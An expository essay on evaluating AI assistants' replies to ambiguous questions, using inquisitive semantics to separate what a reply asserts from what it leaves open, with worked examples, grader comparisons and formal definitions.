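# Scoring what an assistant's reply asserts separately from the questions it leaves open

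## Ambiguous requests and the kinds of reply they get

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is an ordinary thing to ask an AI assistant, and it has two correct answers. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, Kaa, in Disney's animated film of 1967. Scarlett Johansson voiced Kaa in the remake of 2016. The request does not say which film the user means. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use it to illustrate ambiguity, and it suits the purpose because nothing else about it is difficult: anyone who knows which film is meant can look up the name. (Kaa also speaks in films with other titles, such as *The Jungle Book 2*. Leave those aside and suppose that the user means either the 1967 film or the 2016 one.)

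An assistant's possible replies to the request with the missing film differ in how much they assert and how much they leave the user to sort out. Inquisitive semantics is a theory of meaning that separates these two things. Ivano Ciardelli, Jeroen Groenendijk, Salvador Mascarenhas and Floris Roelofsen developed it from about 2009 to study statements and questions in human language. The theory divides a sentence's meaning into the information it conveys and the issue it raises, which is roughly the question it puts to its hearers. Some research on generating questions uses "inquisitive" to mean "curious", but here it is a technical term, and a sentence can raise an issue even if the speaker doesn't care about the answer. No published evaluation of AI assistants appears to measure the issues that their replies raise.

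### Five replies to one request

Here are five replies, in words that an assistant might use:

- a bare answer: "Sterling Holloway."
- a clarifying question: "Do you mean the 1967 animated film or the 2016 remake?"
- an answer for every reading: "In the 1967 film it was Sterling Holloway. In the 2016 film it was Scarlett Johansson."
- an "or" answer: "It was Holloway or Johansson."
- a "might" answer: "It might have been Holloway."

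Suppose the user has just watched the 2016 film. Of the five replies, only the bare answer is then wrong. The clarifying question names nobody, so it cannot name the wrong person. Both halves of the answer for every reading are true whichever film the user meant. The "or" answer is true because one of its two names is right. The "might" answer is also true. As usually understood, "it might have been Holloway" means only that the speaker's information does not rule Holloway out, and an assistant that cannot tell which film the user means cannot rule him out. This holds even though the user, who knows what she watched, could rule him out by checking the credits.

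These true replies are not equally useful to her. The answer for every reading tells her what she wants to know at once, and the clarifying question leads to the answer after an extra turn. The "or" answer does not match the names to the films, so she cannot use the one fact that the assistant lacked, which film she watched. (She may work it out if she knows that Johansson was not alive in 1967.) The "might" answer is worse for her because it suggests the wrong actor and does not indicate that there is a second film. She will probably put the "might" down to the assistant's poor memory for film credits, and she will not realize that naming the film would help.

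If she had watched the 1967 film, the bare answer would have been the best of the five replies because it would have been correct, short and immediate. So the choice of reply depends partly on how likely each film is and how much trouble an extra turn causes. Researchers have made different choices. Min, Michael and colleagues (*AmbigQA*, 2020) had their system answer every reading, to avoid prolonging the user's search with questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, 2023) instead proposed asking a question that lets the user pick the reading. Saparina and Lapata (*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, 2025) have a model answer up to five readings and suggest that asking may be more appropriate when there are more.

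The practical choice raises the question of whether a true reply can still be at fault for what it leaves open and, if so, whether its grade should show this.

### Ambiguity, readings, hedges and abstention

Saparina and Lapata define a question as ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. If Holloway had voiced Kaa in both films, the request would not count as ambiguous, because the answer would be the same whichever film the user meant.

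Researchers usually write each of these interpretations, or readings, as a fuller version of the question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" Tang and colleagues say a good fuller version must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" meets the first condition but not the second, because the original question is about the snake. They count two fuller versions with the same answer as one reading, even if the wording differs.

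This kind of ambiguity is common and easy to miss. Min and colleagues paid annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google, and over half of the questions had more than one. One user had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, presumably not knowing that there were two possible dates. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was which event the question referred to (39%), as with a television couple who marry informally in one season and legally in another. Unclear references to people or things accounted for 23%. The *Jungle Book* request is an example of what *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) calls "version" ambiguity. The paper's own example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films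 of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

"Over half" is probably an overestimate. When Tang and colleagues went back through Min's data to build a cleaner set of 100 questions, they rejected some that the annotators had marked as ambiguous, such as "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" Its supposed readings asked about the version released in 2017, the version released in 2016 and so on, which changes the question instead of interpreting it. Min's team had told annotators to rewrite time-dependent questions in this way, for up to three recent events. The main finding still holds, since plenty of real ambiguity remained after the clean-up, but people can disagree about what counts as a reading.

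A hedge is wording that weakens a commitment, such as "might", "probably" or "either A or B". Published definitions differ. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into three levels. "I think" and "might" make a reply hedged, and "definitely" makes it assertive. The middle level includes both plain statements and words like "likely", so "It was likely Holloway" and "It was Holloway" get the same rating. The instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) use a much broader definition, counting any caveat or acknowledgement of an opposing view as a hedge. Under that definition, a confident essay that treats opposing views fairly is hedged. Hedging rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

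Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know". None of the five replies does this. Some researchers count a clarifying question as an abstention because it doesn't give an answer either. Sadi and colleagues do so in their scoring rules, and the judging instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also count as abstentions replies that cannot fulfil a request because it is unclear. Tang and colleagues keep the two apart. Under their scheme, a model should abstain if it can supply no correct answer, answer if it can supply one, and ask if it can supply two or more. Su and Cardie also use separate labels, and they let one reply carry several because an assistant can both answer and ask. Keeping the labels apart makes sense for the *Jungle Book* request, because the user knows what to say after "Do you mean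 the 1967 animated film or the 2016 remake?" but has no reason to reply to "I don't know".

### Five replies and two boxes

Most tests of factual knowledge compare a reply with a reference answer, the answer the test's makers recorded as correct. One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had one person write each question with its answer and a second person answer it independently. They kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A language model grades each reply. It receives the question, the reference answer, the assistant's reply, written instructions and worked examples, and it returns a label.

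Such judges do well on straightforward replies. Wei's team read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had the same judge grade each reply ten times with the randomness turned up, then looked at the replies whose grades varied most. These included soft refusals and hedges, so the judge is least consistent on some of the replies that matter most here.

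The *Jungle Book* request would not get into SimpleQA, because Wei and colleagues required each question to have a single indisputable answer. For instance, a question writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, but had to ask in which city or at which company. Some ambiguous questions still got through, and they were among the most common faults found in a final check of the set. Suppose a test contains the request, with "Sterling Holloway" as the reference answer because the question writer was thinking of the 1967 film, and the judge has only two labels, "correct" and "incorrect".

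The bare answer passes. The clarifying question contains no name, so it fails, as do "Cate Blanchett" and "no idea". The "might" answer contains the right name, so it will probably pass with the same mark as the bare answer. The marks for the two replies that give two names depend on the judge's policy. Both pass if the reference answer only has to appear somewhere, and both fail if a second name disqualifies a reply. A judge could also pass the answer for every reading and fail the "or" answer, which looks fairer but gives a true statement the same mark as a false one. The five replies differ in whether they contain anything false and in how much they leave the user to find out, and a single mark of right or wrong cannot record both.

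This kind of grading is the norm. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. They point out that such grading gives no credit for expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification, so a model always does best to guess. Suppose ten users send the *Jungle Book* request, six of them mean the 1967 film, and each reply is graded against the film that user meant. An assistant that always replies "Sterling Holloway" earns six points, while one that always asks which film they mean earns none. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue again that accuracy scores reward unwarranted guessing.

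The proposed remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of nine points suits a test in which models should answer only if they are at least 90% sure. Under that penalty, the assistant that always says "Sterling Holloway" gains six points and loses thirty-six, for a total of minus thirty, while "I don't know" scores zero. The penalty therefore removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't distinguish a clarifying question from "I don't know" or settle what an "or" answer should earn.

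Many graders already have a third label, "not attempted". The table shows which label each of the five replies would probably get with "Sterling Holloway" as the reference answer. These labels are inferences from the graders' instructions and worked examples.

| Reply | Two labels only | Wei and colleagues | Haas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | correct | correct | correct |
| Clarifying question | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |
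| Answer for every reading | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| "Or" answer | unclear | incorrect | not attempted |
| "Might" answer | probably correct | correct | correct |

The third label separates the clarifying question from false answers but groups it with "I don't know". The two graders label the "or" answer differently because Haas and colleagues rewrote the rule. They did not want a model to benefit from listing several guesses, so they decided that a reply which never settles on one candidate is not an attempt. Another grader might accept the "or" answer, since the instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accept any reply that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer, and "Holloway or Johansson" arguably covers it. Under the same instructions, the judge ignores linguistic cues, so the "might" in "It might have been Holloway" has no effect on the grade.

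None of these rules has become standard. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on agents that handle very long texts, still uses SimpleQA's original wording, while the grader in *Cortex* (2026) groups uncertain and overly vague answers with outright refusals. The category names are also misleading. In the results that Haas and colleagues report, a column headed "Hedged" holds everything the judge marked as not attempted, so "I don't know" would count as a hedge but "It might have been Holloway" would not.

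Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They acknowledge that their definition of an error cannot count that answer as a mistake, because it is based only on the prompt and the response. They suggest extending the definition to cover hidden context, which would include any relevant fact about the user that is missing from the prompt, such as which *Jungle Book* the user watched.

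## Informational content and issue content

A right-or-wrong grader treats a reply as a claim and compares it with the facts. Logicians long treated sentences in a similar way, representing a statement's content as a set of possible worlds, each one a complete way the facts could be. The content of "Sterling Holloway voiced Kaa in the 1967 film" is the set of worlds in which he did, and anyone who accepts the statement rules out all the others.

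The logician Gottlob Frege proposed that "Is Bill coming?" has the same content as "Bill is coming", but that the speaker requests instead of asserting. *Inquisitive Semantics*, the book-length introduction to the theory by Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen, explains two problems with this proposal. It covers only yes-or-no questions, because no single statement corresponds to "Who is coming?". It also fails when yes-or-no questions appear inside longer sentences. If Bill is staying at home and John knows it, then "John knows whether Bill is coming" is true and "John knows that Bill is coming" is false, so "whether Bill is coming" and "that Bill is coming" must differ in content.

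The theory gives statements and questions the same kind of content because they share words such as "or" and "if", and each can occur inside the other.

### From worlds to issues

Fix the film for now, so that only a fact is open: who voiced Kaa in the 1967 film? Three worlds are enough. In w1 it was Holloway, in w2 it was Johansson, and in w3 it was somebody else. (Real possibilities differ in countless other ways, but those that differ only in ways irrelevant to the question can share a label.)

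An information state, or "state" for short, is the set of possible worlds compatible with some body of information. Someone who knows nothing about the casting is in the state {w1, w2, w3}. Someone who has narrowed it down to Holloway or Johansson is in {w1, w2}, and someone who knows that it was Holloway is in {w1}. The fewer worlds a state contains, the more information it represents. The empty set, written ∅, is the state of someone whose information contradicts itself, so that no world is compatible with it.

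The theory's central idea is that an issue is the set of states that settle it. Describing a question means describing how much a person has to know to settle it. For example, the state {w1} settles "Was it Holloway?" with a yes. The state {w2, w3} settles it with a no, even though a person in that state can't name the actor. The state {w1, w2} does not settle it. In general, a state s settles an issue I exactly when s is a member of I (s ∈ I).

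*Inquisitive semantics* (Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen, 2013), a paper that preceded the book, sets two conditions that a set of states must meet to count as an issue. One is that the set must be closed under subsets, so if it contains a state, it must also contain every smaller state inside that one. This is because extra information cannot reopen a settled question. If {w2, w3} settles "Was it Holloway?", then {w2} does too, because a person who knows that it was Johansson also knows that it was not Holloway. It follows that the empty set belongs to every issue, much as contradictory premises imply everything in ordinary logic.

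The other condition is that an issue must cover the available information. Suppose a person in state {w1, w2, w3} faces an issue that only {w1}, {w2} and ∅ settle. If w3 is the actual world, she can settle the issue only by ruling out the truth. To prevent this, every world that her information leaves open must appear in at least one state that settles the issue. That is, ⋃I = s, where s is the available information and ⋃I (the union of I) is the set of all worlds that appear in any member of I. Such an I is called an issue "over" s. The set {{w1}, {w2}, ∅} is therefore not an issue over {w1, w2, w3}, but it is an issue over {w1, w2}, the state of someone who already knows that it was one of the two actors.

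Roelofsen (2013), in *Algebraic foundations for the semantic treatment of inquisitive content*, gives another reason to require closure under subsets. Suppose a question offers the choice between {w1, w2} and {w1, w3}. Adding {w1} as a third option changes the list but not the question, since anyone who knows that w1 is the actual world could already have picked {w1, w2}. Without closure, the theory would assign the two lists different contents even though they have the same meaning. Closure solves this by expanding both lists to the same set of states.

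Closure also makes conversations easy to model. Suppose there are four worlds, the speakers have already ruled out w4, and someone asks whether the actual world is in {w1, w2} or in {w3, w4}. The open choice should now be between {w1, w2} and {w3}. In their book, Ciardelli and colleagues get this result by keeping the states that belong both to the conversation so far and to the new question. This works only if both sets include every subset of each state they contain. Without those subsets, the conversation would contain only {w1, w2, w3} and the question only {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, so they would have no state in common.

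### One object for two contents

A sentence can convey information and raise an issue at the same time, so its meaning can be represented as a pair, with a set of worlds for the information and an issue. The book starts with this representation and then shows that one of the two components is redundant.

Suppose a speaker conveys some information and raises an issue. Every state that settles the issue should include the information she has just conveyed, because it would be odd to steer a conversation towards a point where people have not accepted what she said. So the union of the issue must lie inside the information. Conversely, if what she said is true, it must be possible to settle her issue truthfully, for the reason given above. So the information must lie inside the union of the issue. The two are therefore equal, and anyone who has the issue can recover the information from it. The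 pair shrinks to a single object, with these definitions:

- An inquisitive proposition P is a nonempty set of information states that contains every subset of each of its members.
- Its informational content is info(P) = ⋃P, the set of all worlds that appear in any of its states. This is what the sentence asserts.
- A state s settles P when s ∈ P.
- An alternative in P is a state in P that no larger state in P contains. The issue content of a sentence is the choice among alternatives that it puts to its hearers.
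- P is informative when info(P) leaves out at least one world.
- P is inquisitive exactly when info(P) ∉ P, that is, when info(P) is not a member of P.

A sentence is inquisitive if the issue it raises would remain unsettled even after everybody accepted what the sentence asserts. If their acceptance would settle the issue, the speaker has asked for nothing further.

The smallest example needs only the worlds w1 and w2, with w3 in the background as the world that both propositions rule out:

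P = {{w1}, {w2}, ∅}

Q = {{w1, w2}, {w1}, {w2}, ∅}

P and Q have the same informational content, {w1, w2}. Both assert that it was Holloway or Johansson, so both are true in w1 and w2 and false in w3. But {w1, w2} is a member of Q and not of P, so Q has one alternative, {w1, w2}, and P has two, {w1} and {w2}. Someone who accepts Q has nothing left to settle, while someone who accepts P still has to find out which of the two actors it was. A grader that checks only for truth would give P and Q the same mark in every world.

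### Four sentences about a meeting

The 2013 paper's richer examples concern a meeting that Peter and Maria may or may not attend. The four worlds are 11, where both attend; 10, where only Peter does; 01, where only Maria does; and 00, where neither does. The table gives the alternatives and the informational content of four sentences. The disjunction appears as the logical formula p ∨ q, where p stands for "Peter will attend", q for "Maria will attend" and ∨ for "or".

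| Sentence | Alternatives | Informational content | Inquisitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peter will attend." | {11, 10} | {11, 10} | no |
| "Will Peter attend?" | {11, 10} and {01, 00} | all four worlds | yes |
| p ∨ q | {11, 10} and {11, 01} | {11, 10, 01} | yes |
| "If Peter attends, will Maria attend too?" | {11, 01, 00} and {10, 01, 00} | all four worlds | yes |

The statement rules out the two worlds without Peter and asks for nothing. The yes-or-no question, which linguists call a polar question, rules out nothing, because its two alternatives together cover every world. To settle it, a person needs to know either that Peter will come or that he won't. The statement "Peter will attend" provides this, and its informational content, {11, 10}, is indeed a member of the question's proposition. "Peter and Maria will both attend" settles the question as well, with information to spare. (A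 stricter relation, compliance, separates replies that keep to the question from those that go beyond it.)

The disjunction p ∨ q rules out the world in which neither person attends and leaves open which of them will. A state settles p ∨ q exactly when it settles p or settles q. Someone in state {11, 10, 01} knows that at least one of the two will attend but can't name one who will, so this state settles neither p nor q and therefore doesn't settle p ∨ q. The alternatives overlap because both contain 11, so if both people attend, either name is a correct answer.

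A person's state settles the conditional question if, among its worlds where Peter comes, Maria comes in all of them or in none. The largest state that gives a yes is {11, 01, 00}, which leaves out only the world where Peter comes without Maria. The largest state that gives a no is {10, 01, 00}. The state {01, 00}, in which Peter is definitely not coming, is contained in both alternatives, so it also settles the question. Most people would feel that "Peter isn't coming" rejects the question's assumption and does not answer it. Ciardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the basic theory can't distinguish rejecting the assumption from answering the question, and they point to extensions that can.

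On the book's analysis, the English statement "Peter or Maria will attend" has just one alternative, {11, 10, 01}, and raises no issue, so the book warns against reading p ∨ q as that statement. English questions with "or", such as "Will Peter attend, or Maria?", express one of three propositions, depending on how the speaker pronounces them.

If the speaker's pitch rises on "Peter" and falls on "Maria", the speaker assumes that one of them will come and wants to know which. The book translates this question as p ∨ q. If the pitch rises on both names, the speaker also allows for "neither", which adds {00} as a third alternative to {11, 10} and {11, 01}. If the speaker says both names in a single phrase with a rise at the end, the sentence is a yes-or-no question about whether at least one of them will come, and its alternatives are {11, 10, 01} and {00}.

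An assistant's written reply has no intonation, so anyone computing its issue content has to decide from the context which of these propositions it expresses. For the falling version of the question, the theory classes p ∨ q as informative, but a speaker who asks it presupposes that p or q is true rather than presenting this as news. Ciardelli and colleagues say the basic theory needs an extra layer to record the difference. Without that layer, a question that offers two options counts as asserting that one of them is correct.

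The theory does not capture some differences between questions. It assigns the same proposition to "Is the door open?", "Is the door open or closed?" and "The door is open, isn't it?" because the same information settles all three. But "yes" does not answer the second, and only the third suggests that the speaker expects the door to be open.

### Removing the issue, removing the information

Two operators separate informational content from issue content. The operator ! removes the issue and keeps the information by replacing P with ℘(info(P)), the set of all subsets of info(P). It turns the small proposition P above into Q. It turns p ∨ q into the proposition whose single alternative is {11, 10, 01}, which is the book's analysis of the English statement "Peter or Maria will attend".

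The operator ? removes the information in P, so the result must cover every world, including those that P ruled out. It does this by adding P*, the set of all states that lie wholly outside info(P), so ?P = P ∪ P*. Applied to "Peter will attend", it adds {01, 00} and its subsets, which produces the polar question. In the logical notation, ?p is short for "p or not p". In classical logic, this formula is the standard example of a sentence that is true whatever happens and therefore carries no information, which is also true here, except that the formula now raises the question whether p.

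The operator ? removes a proposition's information but can change its issue, so "remove the information and keep the issue", the natural counterpart to the gloss on !, is not quite right. Applying ? to the small proposition P, whose alternatives are {w1} and {w2}, adds {w3} as a third alternative. "Was it Holloway or Johansson?", asked by someone who takes it for granted that it was one of them, becomes "Was it Holloway, Johansson or somebody else?", which is a different issue. The operator preserves what the book calls the decision set, the states that either settle P or contradict its information and so establish that nothing can settle it. Together with !P, this is enough to recover P, because P = !P ∩ ?P. In the example, !P excludes the added state {w3}, and ?P excludes the uninformative choice {w1, w2}, so the states they share are exactly those of P.

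The order of the operators matters. Applying ! to p ∨ q and then ? gives the yes-or-no question whether at least one of the two will attend. Applying ? first and then ! leaves no content, since ? removes the information and ! removes the issue.

### Four kinds of sentence

A sentence can be informative or not and inquisitive or not, which gives four categories. The names in the table come from Groenendijk and Roelofsen's *Inquisitive Semantics and Pragmatics*, an early account of the theory.

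| Category | Informative | Inquisitive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | no | yes | "Will Peter attend?" |
| Assertion | yes | no | "Peter will attend." |
| Hybrid | yes | yes | p ∨ q |
| Insignificant | no | no | "Either Peter will attend or he won't." |

The categories depend on the proposition alone, not on punctuation, so "Will Peter attend, or Maria?" with falling intonation is a hybrid even though it ends in a question mark.

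Later work defines these categories slightly differently. Roelofsen calls any non-informative sentence a question and any non-inquisitive sentence an assertion, so a sentence that is neither informative nor inquisitive counts as both. Groenendijk and Roelofsen require an informative sentence to leave at least one world open, which makes a contradiction insignificant, whereas the later definitions count a contradiction as informative because it rules out every world. The later treatment seems preferable for scoring replies, because an assistant that contradicts itself has said something wrong, and labeling the contradiction insignificant, like a harmless truism, would hide the mistake.

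The categories also apply to whole replies. The book combines successive contributions to a conversation by intersection, and the same operation can combine the sentences of a single reply, although the theory was not designed for grading assistants. "Peter will attend. Will Maria?" is an assertion followed by a question. Their intersection has the alternatives {11} and {10}, so the reply is a hybrid that asserts that Peter will attend and leaves open whether Maria will.

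### Why the two contents are not independent

In this theory, informational content and issue content are not fully independent. A proposition's information is the union of its alternatives, so fixing the alternatives also fixes the information. Two propositions with the same issue therefore assert the same thing. This is why ? had to change the issue to remove the information.

Two replies that assert exactly the same thing can still differ greatly in what they leave open. Over two worlds there are two possible issues, the ones in P and Q above. Over three worlds there are nine, and over four there are 114.

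The dependence makes it difficult to say which of two sentences is more inquisitive. The book counts P as at least as inquisitive as Q whenever every state that settles P also settles Q. By this definition, the statement "Peter will attend" is at least as inquisitive as the question "Will Peter attend?", since every state that includes the information in the statement settles the question. Yet the statement raises no issue. The 2013 paper avoids the problem by comparing the inquisitiveness of two propositions only when they have the same informational content. Without a similar restriction, a score for issue content would rate replies as more inquisitive merely because they assert more.

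### When counting alternatives fails

In all the examples so far, a proposition is inquisitive exactly when it has two or more alternatives, and Groenendijk and Roelofsen defined inquisitiveness this way. Their definition was safe because they used a finite stock of basic sentences and hence a finite number of worlds. With infinitely many worlds, it can give the wrong result.

Suppose someone asks for a number at least as large as the number of stars in the universe, which is finite but could be any size. Knowing that there are at most a thousand stars settles the request. So does knowing that there are at most a thousand and one, which is weaker information and therefore a larger state. Every state that settles the request is contained in a larger one that also settles it, so no state is maximal and the proposition has no alternatives. If we counted alternatives, we would get zero and classify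 the request as non-inquisitive. The test info(P) ∉ P correctly classifies it as inquisitive, because info(P) is the set of all worlds, and a person who has ruled out none of them cannot name a number that is sure to be large enough.

For a request with a short list of readings, counting is harmless. It could mislead a grader when the replies concern open-ended quantities.

### Earlier theories of questions

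The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question's meaning is the set of its possible answers, each a set of worlds. The linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed something similar in 1977 but kept only the answers that are true in a given world. These answers look much like alternatives because inquisitive semantics grew out of this tradition.

It is unclear what counts as a possible answer to a question. Asked for Alice's phone number, someone might give the number, say that it is one of two numbers, or say what it starts with. Hamblin and Karttunen count only the full number as a possible answer, but they give no criterion for excluding the other replies. Ciardelli and colleagues instead ask whether we would say that a person who has this information, if it is true, knows what Alice's number is, and whether she could still be wondering what it is. Ordinary speakers can judge both.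 Someone who knows only the first digit does not know the number and may well wonder about it, so her information does not settle the question.

Sets of answers also don't explain well when one question requires more information than another. Anyone who can say how many planets there are can also say whether the number is even, so "What is the number of planets?" requires more information. In inquisitive semantics this relation is inclusion, because every state that settles the question about the number also settles the question about evenness. Bare sets of answers also cause problems with "and". "Will Peter attend, and will Maria attend?" should combine two questions, but the answer sets {yes to Peter, no to Peter} and {yes to Maria, no to Maria} share no member, so their intersection is empty. Combining each answer to one question with each answer to the other works for this example, but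 under that rule joining a question to itself can change it. If the possible answers are "Peter will" and "Maria will", the combination adds "both will" as a third. Inquisitive semantics avoids this problem because intersecting a proposition with itself leaves it unchanged.

Sets of answers also allow one answer to lie inside another, as in "Is John American, or is he Californian?", which sounds wrong to most speakers. In inquisitive semantics the Californian option adds no new states to the proposition, so the oddness has a simple explanation: half of the question is redundant. (An extension of the theory does make use of nested options, to model what a sentence draws attention to, and it is relevant to "might".)

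In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed instead that each world has exactly one true and complete answer to a question. Grouping worlds by their complete answer divides the set of worlds into non-overlapping cells, which form a partition. "Will Peter attend?" has the cells {11, 10} and {01, 00}. Partitions make it easy to say when one question requires more information than another. Although every partition corresponds to an issue, many issues have no corresponding partition. For example, the alternatives of the conditional question about Peter and Maria both contain 01 and 00, but cells cannot share worlds. The same problem affects questions that need only one example in reply, such as "Where can one buy an Italian newspaper?" If the station and the airport both sell them, either place is a good enough answer, but neither is the single complete one.

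The linguist Anna Szabolcsi has cited the strangeness of the question "Who did you marry or where do you live?" as evidence for partitions. Partition theory can explain the strangeness, because joining two partitions with "or" does not generally produce a partition, whereas inquisitive semantics assigns the sentence an ordinary issue. The book's reply is that a single question asking where to rent a car or who could lend one sounds fine, though partition theory would rule it out too. The book suggests that Szabolcsi's example is odd because it is hard to imagine anyone who would be equally satisfied with a spouse's name or an address. The car example seems decisive against a blanket ban on joining questions with "or", but the explanation of the odd case is only a suggestion.

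In 2009, Groenendijk and Salvador Mascarenhas developed an intermediate theory that preceded the present one. It allowed overlapping alternatives but defined an issue by pairs of worlds, according to whether knowing that the actual world is one of the two would be enough to settle the issue. Ciardelli found cases in which pairs are not enough. Suppose someone wants to know where she can buy an Italian newspaper, and they are on sale at the station and the zoo in w1, at the airport and the zoo in w2, and at the station and the airport in w3. If she has narrowed the possibilities down to any two of these worlds, she knows where to go, because any two have one place in common, but if she has not ruled out any of the three, she knows of no place that is certain to sell one. Checking the worlds two at a time therefore wrongly suggests that her question is already settled. In the present theory,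 issues are defined by whole states, and the state {w1, w2, w3} does not settle her question.

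## Two things a request can leave open: the facts and what the user meant

The casting example in the last section specified the film and left only a fact open. An assistant asked "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" may not know the actor, but it also may not know which film the user watched, and more knowledge about cinema wouldn't settle that.

Some questions leave open only what the user meant. A botanist who also cooks knows everything relevant to "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" and still cannot give a single answer, because the pepper is a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking. Tang and colleagues kept this question in their cleaned-up set of ambiguous questions.

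Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, explained the difference with an idealized system that translates a question into a formal database query and then runs the query. The system may be unsure which query the user's words call for, which they call denotational uncertainty. Its database may also have gaps, and they call the resulting uncertainty epistemic. Language models do not work in two visible steps, but one can still write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over the readings d:

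P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

Each term multiplies the probability that the user meant d by the probability of the answer under that reading. Suppose one assistant knows both cast lists and thinks it 60% likely that the user means the 1967 film. Its probability for "Holloway" is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. A second assistant is certain that the user means the 1967 film but only 60% sure that Holloway voiced the snake in it, with Johansson as the other candidate. Its probability for "Holloway" is also 0.6. Asking "Which film?" would make the first assistant certain of the answer but wouldn't help the second, which needs to look up a cast list.

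A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model is unsure of the facts or of what the user meant. In experiments with Google's language model PaLM, Cole's team found that the model's answer probabilities gave some indication of missing knowledge but could not detect ambiguity. Their best method for predicting whether a question was ambiguous was right 58% of the time. Calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time, because 53% of the questions were ambiguous. They suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous. People who type a question into a search engine usually have no answer in mind, which makes accidental ambiguity more likely.

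A better measure compares the uncertainty before and after a clarification. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) discusses a version that takes the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how spread out their probabilities are, and subtracts the average entropy that remains once the assistant knows which reading the user meant. Both assistants start with 0.97 bits of entropy. A clarification removes all of it for the assistant that knows the cast lists and none of it for the other. The same paper criticizes work that classes ambiguity as "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is irreducible by definition, but proposes to reduce it by asking the user. The criticism seems right, since the user knows which film they meant, even though the assistant doesn't.

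Current evidence suggests that models often misjudge why they cannot answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, to report "data uncertain" if the question had no single answer, or to report "model uncertain" if it had one but they could not work it out. Each type of report received an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. On questions that need factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% for "data uncertain" and 29.0% for "model uncertain". On mathematics, one large Qwen3 model scored 84.8% for "model uncertain", while the version trained to reason at length scored zero, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren's team suspects that training to reason teaches models to expect a solution, so when they fail to find one,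 they report that the question has no single answer.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The test also covers more than ambiguity. Many of its "data uncertain" items are mathematics problems with a necessary piece of information removed, which leaves the assistant no short list of interpretations to offer the user.

### Four points instead of two worlds

Inquisitive semantics can represent both kinds of uncertainty at once if each possibility pairs a world with a reading of the request. The model that follows is original. It applies the theory's published definitions to these pairs, which no published work on assistants appears to do.

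What a user meant is also a fact, so a complete description of a world would include it. Separating it from the other facts doesn't change the theory, but it is useful because the two parts of a pair come from different sources. An assistant can look up a film's cast list, but only the user can say for certain which film she had in mind.

The example needs only two worlds. In w, the true one, Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Johansson voiced it in the 2016 film. In v, they swap films, which is historically absurd, but someone who knows only the two names could not rule it out. Pairing each world with each film gives four points, each of which determines an answer to the request.

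| | The user means the 1967 film | The user means the 2016 film |
|---|---|---|
| World w (true) | w67: Holloway | w16: Johansson |
| World v (swapped) | v67: Johansson | v16: Holloway |

The points now play the role that worlds played before, so an information state is a set of points. The request raises an issue, R, with one alternative for each answer:

R = {{w67, v16}, {w16, v67}, {w67}, {w16}, {v67}, {v16}, ∅}

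The alternative {w67, v16} contains the points where "Holloway" is correct, and {w16, v67} those where "Johansson" is. On the table, each alternative is a diagonal. "Which film do you mean?" raises a different issue, F, whose alternatives are the table's columns:

F = {{w67, v67}, {w16, v16}, {w67}, {w16}, {v67}, {v16}, ∅}

R and F have the same informational content, since each covers all four points and so asserts nothing. Each also has two alternatives of two points. They differ only in which points they group together, so a score that only counted alternatives would rate the user's request and the assistant's "Which film?" as equally inquisitive, even though they call for different information.

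Suppose, as before, that the user has watched the 2016 film. She knows what she meant but not who was in the cast, so her state is {w16, v16}. This state settles F but not R, because the answer is Johansson at one point and Holloway at the other. The assistant knows the cast lists but not which film she meant, so its state is {w67, w16}, which settles neither issue. If they pool their information, they reach {w16}, since w16 is the only point in both states. This settles R, and the answer is Johansson, which neither of them knew beforehand. They can get there if the user names the film or if the assistant tells her who voiced the snake in each film.

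### When the film determines the answer

Clarifying questions rely on the film the user means (F) determining the answer (R), which it does only for someone who has the cast lists. The user knows which film she means but still has to ask who voiced the snake.

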